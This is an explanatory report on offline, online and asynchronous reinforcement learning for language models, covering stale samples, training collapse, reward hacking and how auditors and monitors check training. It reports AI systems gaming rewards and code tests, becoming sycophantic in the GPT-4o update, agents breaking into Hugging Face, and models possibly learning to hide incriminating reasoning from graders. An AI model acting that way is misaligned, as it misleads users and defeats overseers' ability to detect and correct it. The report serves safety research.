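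In simulated control tasks, repairing a reward took far fewer preferences than learning one from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test language models, and one of their repaired rewards deteriorated when training ran longer. They also cite earlier evidence that a reward learned alongside one policy can fail to train a new one. A reward model that works well for the policy it was updated alongside may therefore need retesting before developers use it on another.

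## Are schedules between offline and online safer than either?

Many large training systems now use a schedule between offline and online. The policy keeps generating new samples but learns from ones that are a few updates old, or sometimes a hundred. This might keep the better results of online training while leaving some time for checking, though less than offline training allows. Researchers have mostly studied whether training stays stable with old samples, and much less whether old samples change how a policy exploits its reward.

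### Why generation runs ahead of training

In synchronous training, the optimiser waits until the policy has finished every response in a batch. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the time this wastes in a training run at the Chinese delivery company Meituan. At one point, the average response had 3,536 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the longest had 30,720. A processor that finished an average response would have been idle for 88.5% of the time it took to generate the longest.

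Asynchronous training removes the wait by having some processors generate responses continuously while others update the weights. The system periodically copies the new weights to the processors generating responses. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposed this separation for training with a reward model. Meituan's version raised throughput to as much as 2.12 times that of synchronous training. It has been the company's default for asynchronous training since 2025, including for a model with about 500 billion parameters.

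The drawback is that samples age before the optimiser uses them. Suppose the policy starts a response at update 100 and finishes it at update 104, and the trainer uses it at update 107. The sample is seven updates old, four from generation and three from waiting in a queue. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) separates these two parts because they call for different remedies. A smaller queue shortens the wait, but discarding every old sample could bias training toward easy problems, since hard problems tend to need longer responses.

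### How importance weights correct for old samples

The importance weights that Nguyen and colleagues applied to preference pairs also work for single responses. Suppose the old policy μ gave a response 2% of the time, and the current policy π would give it 6% of the time. The response is then three times too rare in the old data, so the trainer multiplies its contribution to the update by

w(y) = π(y) / μ(y),

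which is 3 in this case. A language model writes one token at a time, so the weight of a whole response is a product over its tokens:

w(y) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | earlier tokens) / μ(yₜ | earlier tokens).

Weighted samples from an old policy give the same update, on average, as fresh samples from the new one, as long as the old policy could have produced every output the new one might.

The product easily becomes very large or very small. If a response has 1,000 tokens and training has made each of them 1% more likely, its weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If each token has become 1% less likely, the weight is about 1/23,000.

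*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks this problem with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each response. It estimates how many responses contribute to an update. If 63 responses in a batch of 64 have a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size is 1.13, so the update depends almost entirely on one response. If that response is a reward hack, the policy takes a large step toward it.

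A common remedy, truncated importance sampling, caps the weights. A cap of 8 raises the effective sample size in the example to about 40, but the update no longer matches the one from fresh samples, even on average. *LlamaRL* (2025) describes a trade-off in which a higher cap reduces bias but increases variance.

PPO and GRPO also clip the ratio of probabilities for each token. If r is this ratio and A is the advantage (for GRPO, the response's score relative to its group), each token contributes

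min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

to the objective. With ε = 0.2, a token in a high-scoring response stops affecting the update once r exceeds 1.2, and a token in a low-scoring response stops affecting it once r falls below 0.8. Clipping does not pull the policy back, and it can miss a gradual drift. In the 1,000-token example, every ratio is 1.01, so clipping never acts, although the response as a whole has become 21,000 times as likely.

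### When old samples make training collapse

*GAC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with samples from a version of the policy that was a fixed number of updates old. Training was stable with no lag, but it collapsed at around step 220 with a lag of 8 updates, step 150 with a lag of 16 and step 130 with a lag of 32. Each time, training reward and accuracy dropped abruptly and did not recover.

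Xu and colleagues found a warning sign in the gradients, which give the direction of each update. In synchronous training, successive gradients pointed in nearly unrelated directions. With old samples, they began to line up, so errors accumulated instead of cancelling. At a lag of 16, this started around step 80, well before the collapse. Their remedy is to shrink the part of each gradient that repeats the previous one, and to skip the update if the two are too similar.

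Whether training collapses depends on the size of each update as well as the lag, because larger updates move the policy further between refreshes. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, varying both the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes. In the main experiment, every run was stable when the product of the two settings was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and every run collapsed when it was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. A developer who doubles the refresh interval should therefore roughly halve the learning rate.

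Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended on the learning rate, not the interval. They collapsed after 32 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and after 320 at 10⁻⁷. Xu and colleagues, in contrast, found that a longer lag led to earlier collapse. Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to the nearest refresh and mostly ran one seed per setting, so they could have missed a modest effect of the interval.

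Their results also show why a short trial can mislead. With a refresh every 32 updates and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, rewards improved at first, but training collapsed at update 320. At 8 × 10⁻⁸, the model was still stable after about 1,400 updates. Near this stability boundary, successive gradients aligned only shortly before the collapse, so this alignment, which Xu and colleagues identified as a warning sign, may come late.

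Short lags seem to do little harm. Hu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with lags of up to 1 and up to 3. Both runs earned rewards close to those of synchronous training, though the reward rose somewhat more slowly with the longer lag. They count lag in policy versions, and each version comes after 16 update steps, so their lag of 3 could be longer than Xu and colleagues' lag of 32. In *AsyncFlow* (2025), asynchronous and synchronous training of a 7-billion-parameter model also reached nearly the same reward. Li and colleagues found that allowing longer lags slowed the early learning of an 8-billion-parameter model, most clearly at a lag of up to 8.

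Hu and colleagues also make the stronger claim that lags of up to 3 cause almost no loss of quality, but the evidence for it is weaker. Fresh samples passed the answer check 58.9% of the time and samples one version old 55.6%. They attribute the difference to harder problems taking longer, because it nearly vanished when they compared problems of similar difficulty. But they measured difficulty by the pass rate itself, so any two groups of problems with pass rates between 50% and 75% would have similar averages, whatever the age of the samples. The comparison also covers only lags of 0 and 1, and the pass rate of old samples does not show how well a policy learns from them, so the reward curves are better evidence.

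### How the set-up can decide the result

Pan's October 2026 critique, *Probe the Harness*, shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. Pan compared a new method for handling old samples with standard methods. The new method came out ahead in two separate software systems, until Pan reviewed the code line by line and found four problems.

The most important error disabled clipping in one system's PPO runs. Their accuracy on school mathematics problems reached 73% to 74% and then fell to between 10% and 28%. According to the logs, clipping never acted. The software had compared the current policy with a recomputed copy of itself instead of the old policy that wrote the samples, so every ratio was exactly 1 and the runs had no correction for old samples. With truncated importance weights based on the old policy, accuracy ended between 76% and 79%.

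In the other system, a queue fed the first batch to the optimiser for 33 updates. Truncated importance sampling then ended with a reward of zero in all four runs, but reached 0.70 once every update had a new batch. Pan also found that three runs meant to use different data orders had used the same one, and that two versions of the new method did not match their written formulas. After the corrections, the new method matched truncated importance sampling in the first system and still led by 7 to 10 percentage points in the second.

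Pan's first experiment was close to offline training. The runs lasted 100 updates and refreshed the sampling policy only after 96, so nearly all the data came from the starting policy. The outcome depended more on the correction than on the age of the samples. Song and colleagues also used the verl software, so it would be worth checking which probabilities their ratios used.

Truncation does not always prevent a collapse. Huang and colleagues applied it to whole responses, with a cap of 8, when training a 7-billion-parameter model on samples up to ten updates old. The effective sample size fell first, and then the reward and accuracy dropped sharply. They kept training stable with samples up to 128 updates old by lowering the learning rate whenever the effective sample size fell and changing how the reward is centred.

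In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), truncation recovered only a little of the accuracy that GRPO lost from using old samples, while a new method recovered much more. The table compares these corrections, but only figures within a row are comparable because the studies used different models and tests.

| Study and model size | Age of samples | GRPO without added correction | With a correction |
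|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 1.7 billion | Lag of 16 | 32.9% (38.9% with no lag) | 38.4% |
| Xu and colleagues, 8 billion | Lag of 16 | 48.0% (53.8% with no lag) | 53.7% |
| Pan, 1.5 billion | Refresh every 96 updates | 10–28% | 76–79%, truncation |
| *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, 1.7 billion | Refresh every 128 updates | 39.0% | 40.7%, truncation; 46.4%, new method |

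Other work supports the same conclusion. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) reports that standard GRPO was unusable with a delay of 50 steps. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) found that a simple method designed for old samples matched or beat GRPO on mathematics and programming. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), some forms of KL penalty stabilized asynchronous training that was unstable without one.

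### Collapse is different from reward hacking

The reward falls in all these collapses, so developers can see them in the training log and return to an earlier version of the model. Reward hacking raises the proxy reward, so it looks like progress in the same log. A schedule that prevents collapse may therefore do nothing to prevent hacking, and could even give the policy more time to find an exploit.

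Reward hacking and collapse may also look different in the weights. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the main directions of the weight updates changed much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Restricting updates to directions taken from a clean run delayed the exploit. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, saw successive gradients line up before a collapse. These are different quantities, so the findings do not conflict, but an alarm designed for collapse might miss hacking.

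None of these lag experiments measured how reward hacking changes with lag. Most checked mathematics answers against known solutions, which leaves a policy little to exploit. A better test would be to train with a learned reward model, the setting for which Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed asynchronous training.

A simple calculation suggests such a test might find that lag alone slows an exploit down but does not stop it. Suppose each update increases the exploit's share of responses by 5% of its share in the training samples. With fresh samples, the exploit becomes 100 times as common in about 94 updates. With a lag of 8 updates, the training samples contain the smaller share from eight updates earlier, so the same growth takes about 126 updates. With a lag of 32, it takes about 197.

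Importance weights remove even this delay, because they make old samples reinforce exploits as strongly as fresh ones would. If the exploit has become twice as likely since the policy generated the samples, each copy counts double, and growth returns to 5% per update. Capping the weights would preserve some of the delay.

An experiment would have to separate slower reward hacking from slower learning. A policy trained on old samples may hack less at step 200 because it has learned less overall. Comparing policies at the same proxy reward, and leaving out runs that collapsed, would solve most of this problem.

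### Refreshing the samples every 5, 10 or 100 updates

Semi-online training refreshes the sampling policy at regular intervals. Lanchantin and colleagues tested it with DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The policy generated several responses to each prompt, a grader picked a better and a worse one, and DPO trained the policy on the pair. The grader was an answer checker for mathematics and a frozen reward model for general instructions. The table gives accuracy on the MATH500 test and length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, with a GPT-4 model as judge.

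| Updates between refreshes | MATH500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never refreshed (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| 100 | 58.9% | Unstable |
| 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| 5 | Not reported | 78.7% |
| 1 (online) | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Occasional refreshes gave nearly all the benefit of online training, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that slightly shuffling the data from an online run did no harm. Even refreshing every 100 updates was enough on mathematics, but it made training unstable on general instructions, perhaps because that prompt set was small. One pass through the prompts took only 32 updates, so the policy would have trained on the same responses about three times before each refresh.

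The policies exploited the reward model's preference for long answers, and responses generally grew longer in both online and semi-online runs. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore chose the version of each model with the best length-adjusted reward. This tests quality more fairly but hides much of the hacking, and they do not report how much occurred at each interval. Online training on the reward model alone also lowered MATH500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. The researchers did not run this test with longer intervals, so it is unclear whether a slower refresh would have prevented the loss.

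A longer interval between refreshes gives developers fewer, longer pauses to check samples, but the policy still has many chances to build on an exploit. The runs on general instructions lasted 1,500 updates, so refreshing every 10 updates gives about 150 rounds of new samples, and refreshing every 100 would still give about 15. In the fourth section's example, an exploit took over in six rounds of filtered imitation, and DPO lacks filtered imitation's limit on each round.

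### Does cautious offline training make later hacking worse?

Another mixed schedule trains the policy offline first and online afterwards. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, which the second section introduced, cumulative hacking in the online stage rose from 31.1 to 145.8 as the β used for DPO rose from 0.31 to 2.38. Sahoo and colleagues measure hacking by the gap

proxy reward / |initial proxy reward| − accuracy / |initial accuracy|,

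where accuracy on school mathematics problems stands in for the true reward. The cumulative figure adds up the gap over the online stage and counts only the moments when it is positive.

But the gap was negative for most of training. By the paper's own definition, a negative gap means accuracy did better than the proxy reward relative to their starting values, which is the opposite of reward hacking. The paper instead interprets it as a sign that the proxy overestimates performance. The cumulative figures leave out the negative stretches, so they reflect only the few moments when the gap was positive.

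The scale of the gap is also arbitrary, because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. If the average proxy reward rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the first term of the formula goes from 1 to 6. Adding 1 to every score wouldn't change the reward model's preferences, but the term would go from 1 to only about 1.45. Different starting scores could explain some of the difference between 31.1 and 145.8.

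In the run with the smallest β, the gap reached about −3 million. This could happen if the first accuracy measurement was zero, because the formula adds a constant of about 0.0000001 to avoid dividing by zero. A later accuracy of 36% would then give a gap of roughly that size.

Sahoo and colleagues report that the trend is significant at the 5% level, but this test cannot reach that level with only three results, because they have a one-in-six chance of falling in the predicted order at random. They also fit a curve with three adjustable parameters to the three points and use it to recommend a safe limit for β, though they acknowledge that the fit is exact by construction.

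The paper's explanation is a narrower range of responses, but the three policies had almost the same entropy before online training, as described in the second section. During online training, entropy rose slightly for the most cautious policy and fell for the least cautious one.

The paper's proof also concludes that a larger β raises entropy or leaves it unchanged, although it was meant to show that a larger β lowers it. For example, suppose two responses are equally likely at the start and have rewards of 1 and 0. The best policy under the KL penalty gives the better response 96% of the time with β = 0.31 but only 60% of the time with β = 2.38, so the more cautious policy has higher entropy.

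A fair test would vary β only in the offline stage, keep the online penalty fixed and repeat each setting with several seeds. The evidence is stronger that the data used in an offline stage can make later hacking worse. In Khalifa and colleagues' work, a few hacks in the imitation data had this effect.

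## What can an auditor check before and after an update?

Fixed data give people time to check for exploits, but the value of a check depends on what an auditor can do with it. The auditor may work for the laboratory or come from outside. In this section, auditability means four abilities:

1. to read the data before the model learns from it
2. to block an update
3. to reproduce the run
4. to trace a behaviour to its cause

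Suppose a summariser has started to end its summaries by repeating the opening sentence. An auditor with all four abilities could find the training samples that contain the repetition, keep them out of the next update, retrain the model to see whether the repetition returns, and work out which samples or scores caused it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a related term, *monitorability*, as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A model can be easy to monitor in use even if nobody kept the records that would explain how it learned to behave as it does.

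| Ability | Filtered imitation | Expert iteration | PPO-style training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the data first | Yes, because the whole dataset exists before the first update | Yes, but only one round at a time | Rarely in full, because each batch appears just before its update |
| Block an update | Easy, because training has not started | Easy between rounds, at the cost of a delay | Possible, but pauses leave processors idle, so the decision usually falls to an automatic monitor |
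| Reproduce the run | Needs the kept samples, their order and the training settings | Needs the same records for every round | Needs every batch in order, with its scores and sampling probabilities |
| Trace a behaviour | Simplest, because training did not influence the samples | Harder, because each round shapes the next round's samples | Hardest, because updates and samples influence each other hundreds of times |

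A direct preference method that uses fixed pairs resembles filtered imitation in the first three rows of the table, but tracing is harder because the policy can move probability to responses that are not in the data.

Offline and online training differ mainly in when the evidence appears. A fixed dataset is complete before any weights change, but in an online run, many of the samples that would reveal an exploit exist only because earlier updates made the exploit more common. People can usually read the full record of an online run only after training, when they can still discard the model but have already spent the compute. Either way, someone still has to test the policy's new outputs after the update.

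### How many samples must a reviewer read?

Suppose a run produces a million summaries, in 1,000 batches of 1,000, and one summary in 10,000 contains an exploit. A reviewer reads one summary a minute and always recognises the exploit. The chance that none of n randomly chosen summaries contains the exploit is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

| Summaries read | Reviewer hours | Chance of missing the exploit |
|---|---|---|
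| 1,000 | 17 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 167 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 500 | 5% |
| 50,000 | 833 | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 16,667 | 0% |

One person would need more than eight years to read every summary in the run. But the number of summaries a reviewer must read for a 95% chance of finding the exploit is about three divided by the exploit's frequency, almost regardless of the run's size. If the reviewer recognises the exploit only half the time, that number doubles.

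Filtering can shorten the search. If the reward model ranks every copy of the exploit in the top tenth, the 100,000 kept summaries contain all 100 copies, or one in 1,000. Reading 3,000 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one copy, and takes 50 hours instead of 500. Reviewers of an online run can also concentrate on high-scoring samples, but they have less time.

If each online update takes five minutes, reading 30 random summaries from every batch would keep six reviewers busy around the clock for three and a half days. If the exploit stayed at one in 10,000 summaries, they would have an even chance of finding it by update 231, after the model had trained on about 23 examples of it. They would probably find it sooner if the model started using it more often.

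An exploit this rare might not have time to spread. It would earn about 100 rewards in the whole run, while the patterns that spread in Lyu and colleagues' experiments had each earned at least 234 by the onset of hacking. Their policy was small, however, and a larger one might need fewer rewards.

An automatic monitor can greatly reduce how much a reviewer has to read. Suppose it flags 80% of the exploits and mistakenly flags 1% of ordinary summaries. It would flag 80 exploits and about 10,000 harmless summaries, and one reviewer could check them all in 168 hours. A reviewer reading random summaries for the same time would find one exploit on average.

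One minute per sample is unrealistic for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by the evaluation group METR into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. METR used AI to analyse them, spending roughly $400,000 in API credits, but its investigators were still unsure whether the AI's reports were reliable.

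### Repeating a run

A complete, ordered log makes an online run reproducible in principle, as Tang and colleagues' replay showed. Small differences remain because computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of its additions. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, for example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. In training, many processors add up each gradient together, and the order can vary between runs.

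Rounding matters more if the auditor has only the prompts and random seeds and must regenerate the samples. When two possible next words have almost equal probabilities, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. The rest of the response may then differ, along with its score and the next update.

In asynchronous training, which version of the policy writes a response and which update uses it can depend on how busy each processor is. A complete log has to record which version wrote each token, the probability it gave that token, and the order in which the optimiser used the batches. An auditor who recomputed the probabilities from the wrong version could repeat the error that Pan found, which disabled clipping.

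Storing the text takes little space. Chaudhry's 19,200 responses would take up less than 100 megabytes at 1,000 tokens each, whereas saving the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model after each of 300 updates would take about 4.8 terabytes at 16 bits per weight.

An auditor can replay the training to confirm that the recorded data and code produce the model, but has to change one thing and train again to learn which part of the process caused a behaviour. OpenAI had reason to do this after an automatic scan of past reinforcement learning runs found that graders in some of them had seen the models' written reasoning. OpenAI had already released the affected models. It tries to keep the reasoning hidden from graders because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts.

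Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence about the effects of accidentally giving graders access to a model's reasoning during training. OpenAI found that this access had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, with the same result, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

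Small effects could still have escaped notice. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's samples. Redwood Research considers a hypothetical case in which the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of those samples and got a lower reward each time. That would be 15 samples in every million, although the figure in the review is ten times higher. So few samples would barely change the averages, but in a very large run they might be enough to teach the model not to mention such goals. The reviewer thought this kind of suppression was unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%, and that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the error.

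### From training data to behaviour

Some methods estimate, before training starts, what a dataset will teach a model. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's average internal activity when it shows a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with its average activity when it does not. The difference gives a direction for that trait. *Persona Vectors* then measures how much further along this direction each training response lies than the model's own response to the same prompt. These measurements predicted how strongly the trait would appear after fine-tuning.

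For filtered imitation, a developer could compare the average position along v of the kept samples with the average for all samples drawn. A higher average for the kept samples would suggest that the filter selects for the trait. The comparison could reveal a shift too slight to see in any one response, but only for traits that someone has thought to measure.

Data attribution works backwards from a behaviour to the samples that taught it. When the optimiser imitates a sample z with learning rate η, it changes the weights by η∇log π(z). To a first approximation, the log-probability of some other response b changes by

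η ∇log π(b) · ∇log π(z).

Summing this over every update that used z gives an estimate of how much z contributed to b. With a fixed dataset, an auditor could rank the samples by this estimate and read the most influential ones first. The ranking might also help when harmful traits pass through data that look clean, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether a person can see the trait.

In an online run, the formula leaves out a sample's effect on later samples. Suppose one padded summary in the first batch leads the policy to write 1,000 more, and each of the 1,001 has the same direct effect on the final model. The formula attributes only 1/1,001 of their total effect to the first summary, although the others might never have appeared without it. To measure the first summary's full effect, the auditor would have to remove it and continue the run with fresh sampling, and repeat this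 several times because runs also differ by chance.

### Recovering the reward from the finished model

An auditor without training records can still compare the model before and after training. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses responses from both versions to reconstruct the reward that would explain the change. The method uses the same link between the reward and log(π/π₀) as DPO. It mixes one response from the trained model with several from the starting model and trains a network to identify the trained model's response. To do this well, the network has to give high scores to whatever became more common during training.

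Suppose padding rises from 10% to 40% of summaries. Padded summaries are then four times as common, and unpadded ones fall to two thirds of their earlier share. The recovered score should therefore be higher for a padded summary than for an unpadded one by log 4 − log(2/3), or about 1.8. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, splits the score into features that a person can try to interpret. A feature counts as suspicious if it raises the scores of known hacked responses by much more than usual.

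The recovered rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.89 or higher. Policies trained on the recovered rewards won about half of their comparisons with the original trained policies, and the suspicious features identified hacked outputs with more than 90% precision. However, the method needs some examples of hacking, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that different rewards can produce the same policy. An exploit that appears once in 10,000 responses would also be hard to find in a modest sample.

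The method would recover less after filtered imitation, because exact imitation makes every kept response more likely by the same factor. An auditor could learn which responses passed the filter but not which of them the grader scored highest.

### Automatic checks during online training

An automatic monitor can act on samples before an online update uses them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) first train two models against a frozen reward model. The Hacker learns to get high scores without being caught, while the Auditor uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability A that a response is genuine. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy with PPO, multiplying each reward by A raised to a chosen power. If that power is 1 and A is 0.1, a score of 8 becomes 0.8.

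The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The "retrained" column gives the results of using the Hacker's outputs to retrain the reward model instead.

| Measure | Before PPO | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | PPO, retrained reward model | PPO with Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average summary length, tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 184 | 157 |
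| Gaming of code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The Auditor did this with little loss of useful learning. Helpfulness was 78.6, compared with 79.2 for ordinary PPO, and the success rate on held-out code tests rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. But the model still gamed code tests almost five times as often as before PPO. Beigi and colleagues argue that training against a Hacker prepares the Auditor for the weaker pressure of ordinary PPO, although a policy could still find an exploit that the Hacker missed. Multiplying the score by A also penalizes a suspected exploit only when the score is positive. With A at 0.1, a score of −2 rises to −0.2, which rewards the exploit.

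Other monitors read the policy's internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that activation probes, which are simple detectors, caught hacks that language-model monitors missed when reading the policy's reasoning. Goodfire, which sells tools for examining models' internal activity, found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three open models on three benchmarks. These rates cover more than tampering with a grader, because Goodfire's examples of reward hacking include reasoning about hidden tests and copying solutions from memory.

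### Monitoring in practice

In March 2025, OpenAI described a training run in which an agent discovered two reward hacks that worked in nearly all of its environments. The team noticed both during training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a more formal system that OpenAI had by August 2026. Probes check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more capable automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI made this monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning that involves tools, for models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. Its earlier monitoring had not covered some training runs with tools.

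OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) divides the detection system into activation probes, a model that reviews the flagged cases, an investigative agent, further automated investigation and a human response. By then, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run above a set capability level.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. Monitoring also does not stop every bad update. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. At five minutes per update, training could go through 12 more updates in that hour, and an exploit that grew by 5% per update would become about 80% more common.

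The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A summariser that pads its text does none of these, so this kind of monitoring could miss the padding.

OpenAI has also stopped whole runs. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it tightened security and extended monitoring. It held back its largest planned run for longer and says it restarted that run on 28 August. People can therefore block updates in online training, but only by halting an expensive run.

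Monitoring may also become less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its visible reasoning. Filtered imitation also trains on model-generated data, so choosing it over PPO does not avoid the problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) combines monitoring during training and deployment with fixed tests and adversarial audits, which try to provoke bad behaviour.

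### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update's reinforcement learning included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The usual pre-release tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

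The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI judged such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users tend to favor agreement, a more agreeable model can do well in both training and the trial.

OpenAI could have blocked the release, but it gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' doubts. Its early, tentative assessment was that several changes, including the new reward, better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Testing every combination of just those three changes would take eight training runs, plus any repeats to account for chance.

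A fixed dataset might not have prevented the problem. A filter based on the same ratings would also have favoured agreeable replies, and a reviewer reading the replies one at a time might have found nothing wrong. The extra time would have helped if someone had used it to compare sycophancy in the kept and discarded replies. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when user trials look good.

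## What does training offline cost in performance and in retained behaviour?

Developers might not use a safer procedure if it produces much worse models. A model trained offline may learn less of the new task than one trained online, or it may lose more of what it learned before, including from its earlier safety training.

### Why a reward model helps without adding information

Offline methods such as DPO train the policy directly on recorded pairs, while online training usually uses a reward model fitted to the same pairs. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why online training should ever perform better when it adds no human judgements, as in Tang and colleagues' experiment.

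DPO and online training provably lead to the same policy in the ideal case where the networks can represent matching sets of rewards and policies. The formula r = β log(π/π₀) from the first section matches each reward to one policy, so the best-fitting reward then corresponds to the best-fitting policy. DPO looks for that policy directly, while online training first fits the reward and then uses it to find the policy.

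In practice, the two-step route, which trains a reward model and then uses it to train the policy online, did better than offline training. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with the same DPO loss and settings for both methods. The reward model started from the same network as the policy, plus one extra layer. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the policy on that pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller shares of the data.

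Swamy and colleagues describe a single round of training, in which the starting policy writes all the summaries before the updates begin. They call this online training, but by the first section's definitions it is offline training on a new dataset labelled by a reward model. A developer could have inspected every pair before training and still obtained the gain.

They found evidence or arguments against five explanations for the gap, at least as complete accounts of it:

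| Proposed explanation | Evidence or argument against it |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples are valuable in themselves, as Tang and colleagues concluded | The labels come from a reward model trained on the old pairs, so they add no information about preferences |
| Offline training does not hold the policy close enough to its start | Both methods used the same penalty, and in earlier work an added KL penalty did not fully close the gap |
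| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the data for online training barely improved the result |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved an offline policy when all the recorded responses came from one policy |
| Reward models judge unfamiliar responses better | They did, but they also judged familiar pairs better, which this explanation does not account for |

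One proposed explanation for online training's advantage is that judging a summary is often easier than writing one. Similarly, a model can judge routes through a maze by learning that good routes reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk the maze it has to learn the right direction in every square. A limited dataset may therefore be enough to train a good judge but not a good policy. Online training then searches only among policies that are best according to some simple judge.

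In support of this, reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at picking summaries as larger reward models. The advantage of online training also nearly vanished in two tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. When summaries were only two words long, online training added about one point at most. It added nothing in the other task, where the reward measured how many words of a human-written summary appeared in order in the model's summary. A judge would need to store the human summary, and a policy that had stored it could copy it.

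One result fits this explanation less well. When the recorded pairs came from the starting policy, a round of online training from that policy only matched offline DPO, even though judging responses was presumably still easier than writing them. So the source of the responses probably matters too.

A simple judge can also be wrong, as the length bias in the first section shows.

### How large is the difference in performance?

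Early comparisons were often between PPO and DPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a small example of the problem described in the fifth section, that DPO can favour responses outside its data. In the example, a policy that minimises DPO's loss gives 90% probability to a response the starting policy never gives. PPO's KL penalty rules this policy out, because the penalty is infinite when a policy gives any probability to a response that had none at the start. Real language models give every response some probability, so the penalty would discourage such a policy but not rule it out.

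Lanchantin and colleagues also ran GRPO in the experiment described in the eighth section. It reached 58.1% on MATH500 and 75.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 53.7% and 53.2% for offline DPO. Online DPO did slightly better than GRPO on both benchmarks, so fresh samples seem to have mattered more than the choice of algorithm. With GPT-4o as the judge, GRPO's lead over offline DPO on AlpacaEval was about 17 points instead of 22.

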